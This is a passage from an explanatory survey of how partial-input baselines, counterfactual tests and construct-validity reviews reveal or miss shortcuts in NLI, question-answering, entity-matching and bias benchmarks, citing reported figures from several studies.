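| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
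| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so a single code word doesn't help predict the label. In the most extreme version, these nine combinations are the whole dataset. Both partial-input baselines then score at chance and the full model scores perfectly, although the task involves no understanding of language. An ablation would show that the model needs both inputs.

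Identifiers can combine in the same way. In a dataset of drug pairs, a model that receives both drugs can memorise which pairs had high scores, which a baseline that receives only one drug cannot do.

Feng and colleagues also found a weaker shortcut of this type in the original SNLI. Their classifier was right 70.1% of the time when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. That gain equals 15% of the examples it had got wrong from the hypothesis alone. In one of them, adding the noun "camera" led the classifier to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because children in the training data tend to smile at cameras. They count this as an artefact because a person would see no contradiction between the noun and the sentence. But SNLI's premises are photo captions, and a child looking at a camera probably is smiling, so the boundary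 between a shortcut and useful background knowledge isn't sharp.

A baseline can also miss a shortcut because it wasn't trained to find one. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene from four options. Models prompted with only the options are less accurate on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, which suggests that the filtering worked. But *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the options alone gives higher accuracy on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

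### Full models that don't take the shortcut

A model given the full input does not necessarily use every shortcut that a partial-input baseline can find. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, a language model that scored 0.70 on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 0.91 with both premise and hypothesis. They took 300 examples that a simple baseline had got right and rewrote each premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. One hypothesis said that a girl was riding an ox in a desert. It was false under the original premise, in which she walked the ox in a lush green field, but true under the new one, in which she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara.

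A model that used only the hypothesis would keep giving the old answer after the premise was rewritten. The full model gave the correct new answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change, but in only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. Its average was about 73%, well below its usual 91%. The rewritten examples may be harder, but in some cases the model probably still relied more on the hypothesis than on the new premise. The results are therefore less clear-cut than the paper's title. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong baseline is a warning that a full model might be ignoring the premise, not proof that it is.

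Whether models that see the full input take the shortcut depends heavily on the dataset, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They swapped part of each input, such as the premise, for the same part of a random example, which almost always makes the original answer wrong. Models changed their answers in 97% to 100% of cases on RTE, another dataset of sentence pairs, but in only 47% to 82% on MNLI, a third.

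The strength of the partial-input baseline did not reliably predict how often the full model changed its answer when part of the input was randomly replaced. On three reading-comprehension datasets, these baselines beat the simplest guess by 32 to 71 points, yet the full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time. Accuracy did not predict this rate either. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly re-paired examples to one model's training data, the rate on MNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, but the model's ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because a model could detect a random replacement just by checking whether the two sentences share any words.

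Another difficulty is that newer language models can sometimes work out the missing input. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly on ARC, a test of grade-school science. The models' written reasoning included some superficial tricks, such as picking the odd number out, but the models often tried to guess the question. Their guesses had the same meaning as the real question in 83% of cases when they answered correctly, compared with 9% when they answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues cannot rule out that the models had seen these questions in training.

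### When new data repeat the shortcut, and when they expose it

Štefánik and colleagues found that their question-answering datasets ranged from 0.09 to 0.81 in how well they reflected reliance on shortcuts. They also tested whether these datasets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD, which they had used for training. For this test, they trained a model on each dataset and measured how much less accurate it was on SQuAD questions that a known shortcut could not solve. The average drop was 3.2% for a model trained on SQuAD, but 15.3% for TriviaQA and 16.2% for SearchQA. A model can therefore come to rely on SQuAD's shortcuts more by training on another dataset than by training on SQuAD, and those shortcuts may raise its score on supposedly independent data.

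A dataset that teaches models shortcuts can still be a good test. TriviaQA taught shortcuts strongly, but its ranking of models agreed best with how much they relied on shortcuts. NaturalQuestions taught shortcuts about as weakly as SQuAD, but it gave almost no information about that reliance. The top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the best alternative.

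Data from the same generator are especially likely to repeat a shortcut. In VSI-Bench, a test of visual and spatial understanding, more than half the answers to counting questions are "2". *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that training on such data raised a model's score by 20.4 points with visual input and 18.8 points without it.

In *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the test data happened to expose a shortcut. The task was to decide whether two database records describe the same thing. In a dataset of films, an identical title strongly indicated a match during training, because only 0.5% of the non-matching pairs had one. The rate was 0.4% in the validation data, which researchers use to make choices during training, but 28.7% in the test data. The table shows the results for models that read both records together.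 Precision is the share of predicted matches that are correct.

| Model size (parameters) | Precision, original split | F1, original split | F1, rebalanced split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 96.9 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| 4 billion | 81.7 | 89.5 | 98.3 |
| 8 billion | 76.4 | 85.0 | 98.1 |

The larger models still found nearly all the true matches but also accepted many false ones. When Zhang and colleagues re-split the data so that about 6% of the non-matching pairs in each part had identical titles, the difference between model sizes disappeared. They conclude that larger models relied more on the title. The largest model's F1 had a standard deviation of 11.4 over five runs, so some runs probably avoided most of the problem. Validation scores could not have revealed this reliance, because the title predicted matches as well in the validation data as in training.

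### Construct validity beyond the inputs

A benchmark could pass all these tests and still be a poor measure of the capability it is named after. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes predicting how a model will perform on similar unseen data from interpreting its score as a measure of some underlying quality. The interpretation depends on construct validity.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts and described several parts of construct validity. A benchmark's tasks should cover every important aspect of the capability (content validity), resemble the real setting (ecological validity) and predict later performance (predictive validity). Its scores should also agree with other tests of the same capability (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different ones (discriminant validity).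 Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid. A feature ablation mainly helps with one of the review's eight recommendations, which is to measure only the intended capability.

Ablations don't test whether the answer key is correct, whether its labels come from experts or, as in part of AgentSelect, from retrievers. They also can't reveal where an input came from. For the colonoscopy images that Nataraj and colleagues studied, a program had computed the caption's size word from the correct outline of the polyp, which was later used to score the model's answer. The word was "small" if the polyp covered less than 8% of the image. Removing words from the captions showed that the models depended on the size word, but a reader could take that as evidence that they use text well. Nataraj and colleagues discovered the leak by reconstructing how the captions were written.

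The film dataset may also have mislabelled pairs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two records with the same title, *From Time to Time*, and the same director, Julian Fellowes, that are labelled as different films. They say the release years and running times differ, but the running times, 95 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes, are the same. The record with the later year also lists a price, so it may describe a later disc release of the same film. If many of the identical-title pairs are like this, the larger models lost points for some correct answers. The recovery on the rebalanced data doesn't show that the labels are right, because a model can also learn consistent labelling mistakes.

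An ablation also cannot test the choice of tasks. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their tasks entirely from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. They give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. These questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how a model would do with larger ones. Removing parts of the questions would not reveal this gap, because the benchmark does not contain the harder questions.

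The mix of tasks can even decide which method scores higher. Xu and Gao examined a benchmark of agent failures with 108 artificial errors and 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that reads one step at a time were each right in 50.3% of cases. The classifier did better on artificial errors (65.7% to 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones (54.5% to 20.0%). They tied only because of the benchmark's ratio of artificial to natural errors, and a developer who debugs real agents would care mainly about the natural ones.

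Checking convergent and discriminant validity requires scores from many models on many benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' accuracy rankings on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. An ablation would probably find nothing wrong, since a model needs the passage to answer questions like this. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, which raises scores on many benchmarks and may explain part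 of the similarity.

Removing shortcuts from a benchmark does not guarantee that its scores will better predict performance on other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 models on four common-sense benchmarks, along with revised versions designed to fix known flaws. Three of the revisions ranked the models in much the same order as the originals. Overall, the revised versions were no better than the originals at predicting performance on eight other tasks, such as understanding indirect requests. This may be because the revisions were incomplete, since a model can still solve one of them, GoldenSwag, from the answer options alone. The eight tasks are also small, with between 31 and about 200 items each, so they are only a rough substitute for practical use.

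Evidence from practical use is scarcer. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments of generative AI in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong benchmark scores were often not reliably useful. Documented cases are unlikely to be a random sample, so they can't show how often this happens. Estimating that would require both benchmark scores and practical outcomes for each system, including systems whose deployments were not documented.
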